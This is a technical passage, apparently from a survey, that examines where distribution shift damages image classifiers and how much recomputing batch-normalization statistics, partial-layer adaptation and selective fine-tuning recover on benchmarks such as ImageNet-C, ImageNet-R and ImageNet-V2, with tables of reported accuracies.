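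Nado and colleagues also compared covariance matrices, which record how channels vary together, for the penultimate layer and the class scores. Each eigenvalue of these matrices is the variance along one direction of joint variation. Recomputing the statistics moved the eigenvalues closer to the training values but left a clear mismatch. So each channel's mean and variance can be nearly right while the correlations between channels are still wrong. The comparison covered only the end of a small network, so it doesn't establish how much of the movement in ResNet-50's late layers began with correlations in early layers.

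### Comparing the same image before and after corruption

Damage can also leave means and variances unchanged. If a corruption swapped feature values between images, every channel would keep the same statistics, but the classifier would be useless. Comparing each image with its own corrupted version would detect this.

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* compares a ResNet-50's feature vectors for clean and corrupted images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. The similarity fell steadily over five increasing severities of Gaussian noise, and recomputing the statistics raised it at every severity.

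This supports the view that recomputing the statistics restores the features of individual images as well as making the averages agree. However, the comparison varies the strength of the noise but not the layer, so it does not show where in the network the damage occurs. The method also needs a clean original for every target image, which is available for corruptions and style transfer but not for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-V2.

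*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* also compared BN means and variances between batches in one randomly chosen layer of ResNet-50. Two clean batches with different images had similar statistics, and so did two noisy batches. A clean and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same images. The paper concludes that BN statistics mainly reflect style, not content. But batches of different ImageNet pictures usually contain a similar mixture of objects, so the average content hardly changed between batches. Comparing a batch of dogs with a batch of vehicles would have been a stronger test.

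### Style early, classes late

In *Two at Once*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018) separated style from content more sharply. To change only the style, they compared ImageNet validation photographs with copies that a style-transfer network had repainted in the style of Monet. To change only the content, they split the validation set into two halves of 500 classes each. They also compared Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from European cities, with similar scenes from the game Grand Theft Auto V.

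They measured the symmetric KL divergence at 17 points along a ResNet-50 and averaged it over the channels at each point. In the unmodified network, the divergence between photographs and Monet versions fell with depth and was mainly in the shallow half. The divergence between the two sets of classes was mostly in the higher layers, with a smaller part in the lower ones. The class divergence was evidently weaker, since the published chart enlarges its bars tenfold to make them visible.

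Style changes thus appear in the early layers, as corruptions do under the low-level account. This counts against the claim that renditions change higher-level features *instead* of low-level ones. Repainting a photograph shifts the early statistics a lot, so if recomputing them recovers little accuracy on such images, a lack of early shift can't be the reason. However, repainting keeps most outlines in place, whereas a cartoonist may redraw the whole animal, so the Monet images represent only the stylistic part of a rendition.

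In the experiment with two sets of classes, the change of content shifted statistics mainly in late layers, which supports the other half of the account. The result also qualifies the conclusion that BN statistics reflect style and not content. Both sets consisted of ordinary photographs, and the late statistics moved only because the objects differed. Comparing ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, with statistics from all 1,000 classes would therefore show some late movement unrelated to the renditions.

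Pan and colleagues also tested a version of the network with instance normalization after the first convolution and after each of the first two stages. Instance normalization subtracts each image's own channel mean and divides by its own standard deviation, which removes most differences in overall appearance between images. The divergence caused by appearance dropped sharply at these layers. It also stayed lower in deep layers that had no instance normalization, which bears on whether deep layers inherit the shift from earlier ones. The divergence between the two sets of classes did not drop.

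Part of the style divergence in the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore probably comes from its early layers. The evidence is indirect, because Pan and colleagues trained the modified network with these layers in place, so its later weights had adjusted to them.

Bringing the statistics closer recovered a much larger share of the lost accuracy for a contrast change than for the Monet images. Multiplying the standard deviation of the pixels by 1.5, which raises the contrast, increased the ordinary network's error by 15.7 percentage points but did not increase the modified network's error. The Monet versions increased the error by 30.2 points in the ordinary network and 26.8 in the modified one. A contrast change is close to the kind of shift that a new mean and variance can undo exactly. Most of the accuracy lost on the Monet images depended on something that the normalization did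 not remove.

### Sketches and color filters

In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to sketches. Their method fine-tunes a ResNet-50 while an optimizer searches for the changes in feature means and variances that harm its predictions most. They applied these changes at the end of the second convolutional stage and fine-tuned only the layers after it.

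They then compared ImageNet with three variants: photographs under an Instagram color filter, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet. In the deeper layers of the fine-tuned part, the symmetric KL divergence was substantially smaller than in a standard ResNet-50. The standard network's deep statistics must therefore have moved for the color filter as well as for sketches. The filter recolors every photograph in the same way and leaves the objects unchanged, so movement in deep layers does not reliably indicate a semantic shift.

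Shu and colleagues took these measurements only after the point of insertion, so they don't show whether sketches shift the statistics of the earliest layers even more. Although divergence fell substantially, accuracy rose only from 24.1% to 27.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 7.4% to 11.9% on Stylized ImageNet.

### Different collections of photographs

Li and colleagues based AdaBN on a comparison of two image collections with the same object classes, Caltech-256 and Bing image search. They passed batches of 64 images from each collection through an Inception network trained on ImageNet. Plots of the batch means and variances showed separate clusters for the two collections in both a shallow and a deep layer.

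Two collections can form separate clusters even when the shift between them is small. In a shallow layer, each batch mean averages over thousands of positions per image, so it varies little from batch to batch, and a tiny shift is enough. The plots show that the statistics differ between collections at both depths, but not at which depth they differ more.

Li and colleagues measured distances on Office, a set of pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The table gives the average symmetric KL divergence between pictures from Amazon and those from each of the other two sources, at a shallow layer (the second convolution) and a deep layer (the last group of convolutions).

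| Target | Layer | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | Shallow | 0.0716 | 0.0227 |
| Webcam | Deep | 0.0614 | 0.0134 |
| SLR camera | Shallow | 0.2307 | 0.0266 |
| SLR camera | Deep | 0.0502 | 0.0140 |

Before adaptation, the statistics had shifted about equally at both depths for the webcam, but more than four times as far in the shallow layer as in the deep one for the SLR camera. All three sources contain the same object classes, so even among ordinary photographs the shift does not follow a single pattern across depths. Recomputing the BN statistics reduced the divergence by 68% to 88%. Because this changed every BN layer at once, it is unclear from these figures how much of the deep layer's improvement came from corrected inputs from earlier layers.

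### Why the depth profiles disagree

Schneider and colleagues found large shifts at both ends of a ResNet-50 for corrupted images. Pan and colleagues found that the shift declined with depth in the same architecture for Monet-style images. Shifts from corruptions and painting styles may vary differently with depth, but the two measurements also differ in other ways.

One difference is in the standard deviation. Pan and colleagues average each channel over all positions in an image, then take the standard deviation of these averages across images. A BN layer takes it over all positions and images together, which gives a larger value. Suppose a channel's individual values have a standard deviation of 2, its image averages have one of 0.5, and its mean rises by 0.5. That rise is a quarter of the BN layer's standard deviation but one full standard deviation of the image averages, so the squared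 distances are 0.06 and 1.

This difference is probably greatest in early layers. An edge detector responds strongly in one corner of a picture and not at all in another, so averaging over positions removes most of its variation. A late channel has only a few dozen positions, and each depends on much of the image, so its averages keep more of the variation. Some of the decline with depth may therefore come from the formula.

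Pan and colleagues used an unadapted network, where shifts in the early layers carry forward, yet the divergence was still smaller in the late layers. A trained network apparently filters out some style differences by itself. With corruptions, the late distances remained large even though the earlier layers had already been adapted. At face value, the two results suggest that corruptions do more lasting damage to the features than a change of painting style does. But this is hard to reconcile with the small accuracy gains on stylized images, and researchers would have to measure both shifts with the same formula before drawing that conclusion.

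Averaging over channels discards information in both cases. In a layer with 256 channels, the average squared distance is 0.0625 whether one channel moves by four standard deviations and the rest stay still, or every channel moves by a quarter of a standard deviation. The single displaced channel might be one that the classifier doesn't use, or one it relies on to tell two breeds of dog apart. None of the distances weights channels by their importance for the prediction, which is one reason to check separately whether distance predicts error.

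These layer-wise distances also treat each channel separately. Schneider and colleagues use diagonal covariance matrices, which leave out correlations between channels, and they expect that full matrices would improve their estimates. A BN layer cannot adjust these correlations, so the diagonal version is suitable for measuring what recomputation can change, but it misses any shift in the correlations that remains afterwards.

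Li and colleagues had practical reasons not to align correlations in every layer. A batch usually contains fewer images than a layer has features, so the estimated covariance matrix is singular and has no inverse. Inverting one for every layer would also take a lot of computation. They combined AdaBN with CORAL, a method that aligns correlations in the last layer only. Adding CORAL raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 77.2% on Office and lowered it from 51.7% to 51.2% between Caltech-256 and Bing. Either wrong correlations in the last layer explain little of the remaining error on these photographs, or CORAL corrects them poorly. Neither experiment tested correlations in earlier layers, where the inherited shifts would begin.

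### Newly collected photographs

On ImageNet-V2, the statistics should hardly move at any depth. Schneider and colleagues and Nado and colleagues both inferred that they don't, because recomputing them did not improve accuracy. The inference is reasonable for BN statistics, but accuracy would also fail to improve if the late layers had moved in a way that recomputation cannot repair.

None of the six works measures corruptions, renditions, sketches and newly collected photographs in one network with one formula. A fair comparison would match the classes on both sides, for example by comparing ImageNet-R with photographs of the same 200 classes. It would report distances per channel, so that a layer's width doesn't inflate its distance. It would also measure every layer twice, once with source statistics in all the layers before it and once with recomputed ones. If a distance in a late layer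 disappeared in the second measurement, it would have come from uncorrected means and variances earlier in the network. A distance that remained could still come from altered correlations or destroyed patterns, so the comparison would also need experiments that adapt only some layers.

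## Experiments that adapt only some layers

Layer-wise distances give a channel the same weight whether or not it affects the classifier's output, so a large shift may lower accuracy less than a small one. To measure the effect on accuracy directly, researchers recompute the statistics in some layers, keep the source statistics in the others, and compare the resulting accuracies.

When the early layers keep their source statistics, the later layers still recompute theirs on the distorted inputs and undo some of the damage. Accuracy may therefore hold up even if the damage began in the early layers, so these results need careful interpretation.

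### Omitting the first or last layers

Burns and Steinhardt varied which of the 37 BN layers in a WideResNet-40-2 had their statistics recomputed on CIFAR-10-C, leaving out the first or last 0, 1, 4 or 16. They also limited the target images to the first few of the ten classes, though the network could still predict any of the ten. Recomputing the statistics in every layer raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% when all ten classes were present, but accuracy was below 50% when the images were all airplanes, the first class.

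Using the source statistics in the last 16 BN layers kept accuracy high even with one class, while using them in the first layers did not help. The harm from label shift therefore arises mainly in the late layers, though "late" is broad here. The network has three stages of 12 BN layers and one more at the end, so the last 16 include the whole third stage and the last three layers of the second.

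The early-layer claim is about corruptions, so the relevant test is the one with all ten classes present. If corruptions did their harm mostly in early layers, leaving the last 16 layers unadapted should barely reduce accuracy in that test. The experiment included this case, but Burns and Steinhardt discuss only how accuracy changes as classes are removed. The one-class result is weak evidence that source statistics in the late layers work acceptably on inputs that the first 21 layers have corrected. It is weak because a network with source statistics throughout would also avoid the harm from label shift, and its ten-class accuracy of 72.3% is well above 50% too.

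On TinyImageNet-C, omitting the last layers again helped, but the difference from omitting the first layers was smaller. That run also estimated the statistics differently, from target images with the random crops and flips used in training applied. The smaller difference may come from the dataset or from this change.

### Mixing source and target statistics

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, replaced the choice between old and new statistics with a weight $\alpha$ for every channel:

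$$\tilde{\mu} = \alpha\mu_t + (1-\alpha)\mu_s, \qquad \tilde{\sigma}^2 = \alpha\sigma_t^2 + (1-\alpha)\sigma_s^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ fully recomputes the statistics, and setting $\alpha = 0$ keeps the source statistics. The mixing formula of Schneider and colleagues lacks the last term, which is the extra variance from pooling two groups with different means. In the brightness example, an even mixture again has mean 6.5, but the last term raises its variance from 6.5 to 12.75.

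Lim and colleagues set the weights using labeled source images, before the network processes any target data. They altered copies of the training images, for example by changing or inverting the colors. For each channel, they compared the changes to the BN scale and offset that would reduce the network's error on the original and on the copy. If the two changes pointed in different directions, they treated the channel as sensitive and gave it a high initial $\alpha$. They then trained the weights on altered images, with a penalty for moving far from the initial values, and froze everything else in the network.

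For CIFAR-10, again with WideResNet-40-2, the learned $\alpha$ was lower in deeper layers. Lim and colleagues suggest that these layers contain less information about the domain and so need less correction. This matches the early-layer claim, but sampling noise could also explain the pattern. A batch of 200 images almost never contains exactly 20 of each class, and these chance differences shift the means of late channels that separate the classes. Training may have lowered $\alpha$ in late layers because the target statistics there are noisy. The alterations were also all low-level or geometric, so the pattern doesn't show which layers a sketch would disturb.

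An ablation on CIFAR-10-C helps separate these explanations. Lim and colleagues averaged the learned weights within each layer and then over the whole network, which gave a constant of about 0.40. The table lists error rates in percent at the highest severity, by batch size.

| Weights | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 11.7 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
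| Average for each layer | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| One constant | 12.1 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 21.3 |

The constant did slightly better than the averages that declined with depth for batches of 16 or more images, but clearly worse for batches of four or fewer. The decline with depth therefore helped when batch statistics were unreliable, which fits the noise explanation better than the idea that late layers have nothing to correct. The differences between channels within a layer helped at every batch size.

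Lim and colleagues also trained one weight per layer directly. At a batch size of 200, this gave an error of 13.1%, worse than using the constant, even though training could have set every layer's weight to that constant. The best weights for the altered training images were evidently not the best for the corruptions, so the learned weights don't reliably show where in the network corruptions do their damage.

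Low weights in late layers gave some protection against label shift. Lim and colleagues sorted the target images by class, so that most batches of 200 contained a single class. Full recomputation then raised the error from the unadapted network's 18.3% to 77.6%. With the learned weights, the error still almost doubled, to 35.8%.

On ImageNet-C, with batches of 64, ResNet-50's error was 72.2% with the learned weights and 74.2% with full recomputation. With batches of four, the errors were 77.0% and 85.7%. These comparisons are more useful than the absolute figures because the unadapted network's error of 93.3% is well above the roughly 82% that other researchers report for the same architecture at the same severity.

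Mixing also changed the result on ordinary photographs. Lim and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel in the street scenes of Cityscapes, then tested it on Mapillary, another collection of street photographs. With batches of two, full recomputation lowered the score for overlap between predicted and true regions from 54.4 to 47.6, while the learned mixture raised it to 56.9. The statistics may therefore still need correction even when full recomputation lowers the score. However, the comparison didn't include a constant mixture, so the benefit may have come from using less of a noisy estimate in every layer.

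### Retraining one block with labels

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a stronger form of adaptation. They froze all of a trained network except one block of consecutive layers, then retrained that block on a small set of labeled target images. Their seven main tasks cover three kinds of shift. Input-level shifts corrupt the images, while feature-level shifts keep the classes but change their subtypes, such as which vegetables appear under "vegetable". Output-level shifts change how features relate to labels. In CIFAR-Flip, for instance, label 0 becomes 9 and label 1 becomes 8.

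The table shows accuracy on target images, in percent. The two CIFAR tasks use ResNet-26, which has three blocks and a last layer. The other tasks use ResNet-50, which has four blocks and a last layer.

| Task | Kind of shift | Best part to retrain | Before | Best part only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Input | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
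| Living-17 | Feature | Middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | Middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | Output | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Output | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

The order agrees with the low-level account, in which corruptions need repairs to early layers and new subtypes need repairs to later ones. Some of the margins over full retraining are small, and the one on Living-17 is within the standard error. The differences between blocks were larger when Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, divided into four blocks. Retraining only the first, second, third or fourth block gave accuracies of 75.3%, 81.6%, 86.1% and 82.9% respectively, compared with 77.3% for retraining everything. The experiments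 support the account for new subtypes, but none of them tests it on renditions such as paintings and sketches, or on the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2.

Another transformer showed a similar pattern on a medical dataset and a satellite dataset. For tissue slides from a new hospital, where lighting and staining differ, retraining only the layer that reads in the image gave 95.6%, against 92.3% for retraining all layers. For satellite pictures from a new region, retraining the last three blocks worked best, giving 44.9% against 38.9% for all layers. With a different training algorithm, the advantage on the slides shrank to half a percentage point.

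Retraining changes the filters themselves, which recomputation cannot do. Lee and colleagues analyze a two-layer network $f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$, in which $B$ holds the first layer's weights, $\phi$ is the rectifier and $v$ holds the last layer's weights. Suppose a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and leaves the labels alone. A new first layer $BA^{-1}$ then undoes it exactly, because

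$$BA^{-1}(Ax) = Bx .$$

If $A$ only multiplies every pixel by 1.5, recomputing the means and variances corrects it by dividing each channel by 1.5. If $A$ is a blur, $A^{-1}$ has to combine neighboring pixels, which no single multiplication and addition per channel can do. Successful adaptation in the first block therefore shows that an early repair is possible, but that repair may have little to do with means and variances.

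A separate theorem covers the advantage over full retraining, under much narrower assumptions. The network has no rectifier, and the proof uses a single hidden unit, so the prediction is $v\,b^\top x$ with one number $v$ and one vector $b$. The network already fits the source data perfectly. Half the target inputs resemble source inputs, half are orthogonal to them, and the same rule labels both. There are enough labeled target examples to cover the new directions but too few to cover all the old ones.

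Full retraining then changes $v$ as well as $b$. If $v$ goes from 1 to 1.2, predictions become 20% too large in every old direction that no target example covers, because training leaves $b$ unchanged there. Retraining only the first layer avoids this error and reaches zero loss. The theorem proves that full retraining can be worse when labels are scarce, but not that real corruptions resemble this case. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments, the advantage of retraining only the first block did shrink as the number of labeled images grew.

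The best layers to retrain also need not be the damaged ones. Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then retrained each part in turn. When they damaged the first block, retraining it restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the third block reached only 48.0%. Later blocks could not make up for early damage, which strengthens the evidence from corruptions. But when they damaged the last layer, retraining the third block worked as well as retraining the last layer itself (92.0% and 91.8%).

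Lee and colleagues also tried adaptation without labels. They used MEMO, which makes altered copies of one test image and adjusts the weights so that the average prediction across the copies is more confident. When they reset the network after each image, adapting every layer worked best on CIFAR-10-C, with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the first layer alone and 67.8% without adaptation. When they let the changes accumulate, adapting the first layer alone reached 75.4% and adapting the full network only 69.7%. On ImageNet-C, they used a transformer that had 46.5% accuracy without adaptation. Accumulated changes to all layers reduced this to 1.8%, while changes to the first block raised it to 49.0%. Adapting early layers therefore works better partly because changing them repeatedly does less harm.

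Lee and colleagues had less success in the closest test to statistic recomputation, where they froze layers with Tent, which recomputes BN statistics and also trains each layer's scale and offset. They report that this did not produce the expected results, and they did not pursue it.

### Restoring features from the first layer upward

Unlabeled images can also guide changes to a model's weights if the aim is to restore the source features. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) define a measurement shift as one where restoring the source features is enough to restore performance. A new scanner or a blurred lens usually causes a measurement shift. The shifts between the Office image collections, on which Li and colleagues tested AdaBN, are not measurement shifts, because "desk chair" refers to visibly different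 objects in different collections. The definition depends on whether restoring the features would work, so it can't be used to predict from the images alone which shifts are repairable.

Eastwood and colleagues' method stores a histogram of each class score and of each feature just before the final classifier, computed on source images. On target images, it retrains the layers before the classifier until the new histograms match the stored ones, as measured by a symmetric KL divergence. A histogram records more than a mean and a variance. On clean CIFAR-10 images, many features have two peaks, which Eastwood and colleagues interpret as "present" and "not present". Under impulse noise, the two peaks merge into one with a similar mean, and recomputing the BN statistics does not separate them again.

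The basic version retrains all these layers at once. The bottom-up version trains the first block for 30 passes through the data, then trains the first two together, and so on up the network. The idea is that if the first block again produces the right edges from a blurred image, the later blocks can stay almost as they were. The table compares the accuracy of both versions, in percent, with that of simpler methods. EMNIST-DA consists of handwritten characters in 47 classes under 13 shifts.

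| Method | EMNIST-DA | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.5 | 57.8 | 36.4 |
| Statistic recomputation | 46.2 | 80.4 | 56.6 |
| Retraining to match means and variances | 51.8 | – | – |
| Retraining to match means and covariances | 67.9 | – | – |
| Retraining to match histograms, all layers at once | 74.4 | 87.2 | 65.5 |
| Retraining to match histograms, bottom-up | 86.1 | 89.4 | 68.5 |

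On EMNIST-DA, matching only means and variances left most of the damage, even when the weights could change. Some of the dataset's shifts put brick or grass textures behind the characters and alter the background and the character separately. These shifts are low-level, but a single multiplication and addition per channel can't describe them. Still, updating the first two blocks of the five-layer network was enough for many of the shifts. These results support the claim that the repair belongs in early layers much more than the claim that the damage lies in means and variances. The CIFAR corruptions fit both claims better, since recomputing the means and variances alone recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

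The gain from bottom-up training was largest under severe shifts and with little data. Accuracy rose from 15.3% to 84.6% on one EMNIST-DA shift, chosen because recomputation failed on it, but only from 86.4% to 87.0% on a mild one. With five target images per class, average accuracy over all shifts rose from 50.8% to 78.0%. On tissue slides from new hospitals, with the full set of target images, the two versions were practically equal (89.5% and 89.7%). Eastwood and colleagues used labeled target images to choose the learning rate, so these figures are somewhat better than a user without labels could expect.

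Bottom-up training changed mainly the early layers, but partly because the procedure lets them change first. Training that starts from the top would be a fair control. Lee and colleagues compared the two orders using labeled data and gradual unfreezing. On CIFAR-10-C, starting from the first layers gave 80.5%, against 78.8% from the last layers. On Entity-30, which has new subtypes, starting from the last layers did better, with 77.8% against 69.9%. The direction of both differences fits the low-level account, though the difference on corruptions is modest.

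Eastwood and colleagues also tested whether shifts in late layers come from earlier ones. Under one EMNIST-DA shift, called crystals, the distributions of feature values changed in every layer of the network. After they retrained only the first layer, the distributions in all later layers returned close to normal. In ResNet-50, the late-layer distances that Schneider and colleagues found persisted after they recomputed the normalization statistics, but retraining weights can also repair altered correlations between channels, which recomputing statistics cannot. The crystals test covers only one shift in a five-layer network, with ten features plotted per layer. It shows that a shift in every layer can have a single early source, but not how often this happens in larger networks.

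## Gains compared across kinds of shift

If the low-level account is right, recomputing the statistics should help most with corruptions and stylized images, less with renditions, and hardly at all with newly collected photographs. Adaptation gains only partly follow this order. Stylized images gain little, and corrupted images gain almost nothing when those with different corruptions are mixed together.

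### Results for one network

Schneider and colleagues tested the widest range of shifts. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50 in percent, converted from error rates where necessary. The last column is the share of the original errors that recomputation removed.

| Test set | Before | After | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption and severity at a time | 39.2 | 50.7 | 11.5 | 19% |
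| ImageNet-C, corruptions and severities shuffled | 38.9 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 | 3.9 | 6% |
| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 | 2.2 | 3% |
| ImageNet-A | below 1 | below 1 | – | – |

On ImageNet-V2, accuracy with the new statistics approached that of the unadapted network as the number of images grew, but did not exceed it.

The number of images needed for a benefit follows a similar order. When Schneider and colleagues discarded the source statistics completely, about eight images were enough to improve on the unadapted network on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R took more than 32, and ObjectNet took more than 64 according to one passage of the paper and more than 128 according to another. This agrees with their error formula, in which the correction outweighs the sampling error with fewer images when the shift in a channel's mean is larger. The part of the shift that all images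 share therefore seems largest for corruptions and smallest for ObjectNet.

Label shift complicates the comparison because ImageNet-R contains only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ObjectNet about 100, while each ImageNet-C condition contains all 1,000 in their original proportions. The gains of 3.9 and 2.2 points may therefore understate how well recomputation corrects for changes in the images themselves. Testing ImageNet-C on the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R would show how much of the difference comes from label shift.

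### Cropped training images and uncropped test images

Burns and Steinhardt used the same pretrained ResNet-50 for their ImageNet tests, and a WideResNet-40-2 for the smaller datasets. They estimated the target statistics either from the unaltered test images or from test images with the random crops and flips used in training. In both cases, the network classified the unaltered images. Accuracies are in percent.

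| Test set | No adaptation | Ordinary recomputation | Recomputation with training crops and flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

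The second method is worth trying because ordinary recomputation lowers accuracy by up to 3.5 points even on test images with no distribution shift, as the first three rows show. The source statistics describe cropped training images, and the test images are not cropped in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the training program pads each picture with zeros before cropping it. In one first-layer channel that Burns and Steinhardt examined, the padding produced a tall spike in the histogram of values. Without the padding, the spike disappeared and the channel's mean fell. Recomputation then raised all the remaining values, although they had been correct.

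Estimating the statistics on cropped and flipped images removed the losses on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 63.2% without adaptation to 63.8%. (The paper's text attributes the 63.2% to ordinary recomputation, but its table lists it as the accuracy without adaptation.) The loss of 2.3 points under ordinary recomputation therefore doesn't show that adapting to new photographs is harmful in itself. But the mismatch in cropping may not explain the whole loss, because ordinary recomputation lowered accuracy by only half a point on the original ImageNet validation images.

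On ImageNet-C, the same correction lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%, so the adaptation gain fell from 8.8 to 5.2 points. On Stylized ImageNet, the gain fell from 3.1 to 1.3 points. Burns and Steinhardt do not explain these exceptions. One possible reason is that ImageNet training usually takes a random crop of each picture and enlarges it, which also enlarges grains of noise and widens blurred edges. The resulting statistics then describe a coarser corruption than the one in the test images. The crops for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet only move the picture by a few pixels, and the correction helped on the corrupted versions of both datasets.

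How the statistics are estimated affects the evidence for the low-level account. With ordinary recomputation, the gain on ImageNet-C is 11.1 points larger than the gain on ImageNet-V2. With training crops and flips, it is 4.6 points larger. Corruptions still benefit more, but the difference shrinks by more than half.

The gain also depends on the procedure each study used. Schneider and colleagues gained 11.5 points on ImageNet-C with the same pretrained network, 2.7 more than Burns and Steinhardt. A difference of two or three points between datasets tested by different groups is therefore hard to interpret.

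### What new photographs can test

Nado and colleagues found a larger loss on ImageNet-V2. The accuracy of their ResNet-50 fell from 62.0% to 58.3%, and that of an ensemble of ten networks fell from 65.5% to 62.1%. They expected some loss, because the source statistics still describe these images accurately and statistics estimated from a batch at prediction time are noisier. All three groups found that new means and variances can repair little or nothing on ImageNet-V2.

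This agreement is weaker support for the low-level account than it appears, because ImageNet-V2 may contain little change in high-level features either. Its three versions come from one pool of candidate pictures and differ in how often annotators had chosen a picture as an example of its class. Accuracy differs by 14 points between the versions. Schneider and colleagues cite an analysis in which the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 shrinks from 11.7 points to 3.6 after correcting for noise in those selection frequencies. If most of the remaining difficulty comes from which pictures the annotators selected, a zero gain shows that recomputation does not help with hard pictures, but it is weak evidence about new viewpoints or subtypes.

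ObjectNet is a better test of such changes because its photographs deliberately show objects from new viewpoints and against new backgrounds. The gain on ObjectNet is small, at 2.2 points. New backgrounds change colors and textures as well as context, so part of this shift is low-level, and a small gain is consistent with the low-level account.

ImageNet-A provides almost no information about the gains from recomputing statistics, because it was designed so that a ResNet-50 would start close to zero accuracy. Nado and colleagues used DenseNet-121 instead and measured an accuracy of 1.80% before recomputation and 1.87% after. They suggest that the source statistics may not represent such images well, but the difference is only about five of the 7,500 images.

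### Stylized images and renditions

Burns and Steinhardt cite a relative gain of 43% for Stylized ImageNet, which exceeds the 23% on ImageNet-C only because accuracy on Stylized ImageNet starts much lower. Recomputation removed a larger share of the errors on ImageNet-C (14%) than on Stylized ImageNet (3%). It also removed 3% of the errors on ObjectNet, whose shift has much less to do with texture.

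The variety of artworks in Stylized ImageNet is probably not the only reason for its small gain. Pan and colleagues used a single painter's style for their Monet images, but normalizing each image within the network still prevented only a small part of the damage.

Adaptation gained 3.9 points on ImageNet-R, more than on Stylized ImageNet both in points and in the share of errors removed, although ImageNet-R's renditions often redraw the object as well as changing its surface. Networks trained to be more robust also improved. Schneider and colleagues tested eight networks, including ones trained with adversarial noise and with several kinds of altered images, and found gains of 5.1 to 11.5 points on ImageNet-C and 1.8 to 5.3 points on ImageNet-R.

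If recomputation repaired the same low-level disturbance in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, networks that gained more on one should also gain more on the other. Across these eight networks, the correlation between the two gains is only about 0.2. For example, training with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reduced the gain on ImageNet-C from 11.5 to 6.4 points but slightly raised the gain on ImageNet-R, to 4.3. Eight related networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that recomputation repairs partly different disturbances in renditions and corruptions.

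ImageNet-R combines changes of style with large changes of shape and perspective, as Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench*. A cartoon dog, for example, may have flat colors, enormous eyes and an upright posture. A single gain for the dataset therefore doesn't show which of these changes recomputing the statistics can correct.

Dünkel and colleagues built their own benchmark to try to separate these changes. An image generator produces a picture of an object, and a small trained addition to the generator gradually makes the picture more like a cartoon, a pencil sketch or a tattoo, or adds snow or fog. They switch on the addition only after the first quarter of the generation steps, when the layout of the picture is already largely fixed. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes, with eight changes of style and six of weather or airborne dust.

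A ResNet-50 correctly classified 91% of the unaltered generated pictures and 72% of the most strongly altered ones, averaged over all 14 changes. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 27% on ImageNet-R in the same study. The large difference suggests that shape and perspective account for much of ImageNet-R's difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because the average includes weather changes, and a filter removed generated pictures that no longer seemed to show the right class.

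Recomputing the statistics separately for each style and strength in this benchmark would be a more direct test. If the gain on cartoons stayed small while the outlines stayed in place, changes of shape could not explain the small gain.

### Shuffled corruptions

In the shuffled version of ImageNet-C, the shift is still low-level but is no longer the same for every image. These two properties usually occur together. Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruption types and severities, so a noisy picture might share a batch with a foggy one and a blurred one. Each picture had the same kind of low-level damage as before, and accuracy without adaptation was almost the same, but the gain from adaptation fell from 11.5 points to 0.2.

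Schneider and colleagues conclude that recomputation helps only with systematic shifts, which change every image in nearly the same way.

Mixing matters because the statistics are specific to each corruption. Schneider and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to each corruption and then tested it on clean ImageNet photographs. The table averages the results over the corruptions in each family. Errors are in percent, and gains are calculated from the unrounded figures.

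| Family | Error without adaptation | Error after adaptation | Gain (points) | Error on clean photographs after adapting to the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3 | 58.4 | 14.9 | 93.6 |
| Blur | 64.9 | 55.7 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| Weather | 53.9 | 43.8 | 10.0 | 43.7 |
| Digital | 54.4 | 41.5 | 12.8 | 46.2 |

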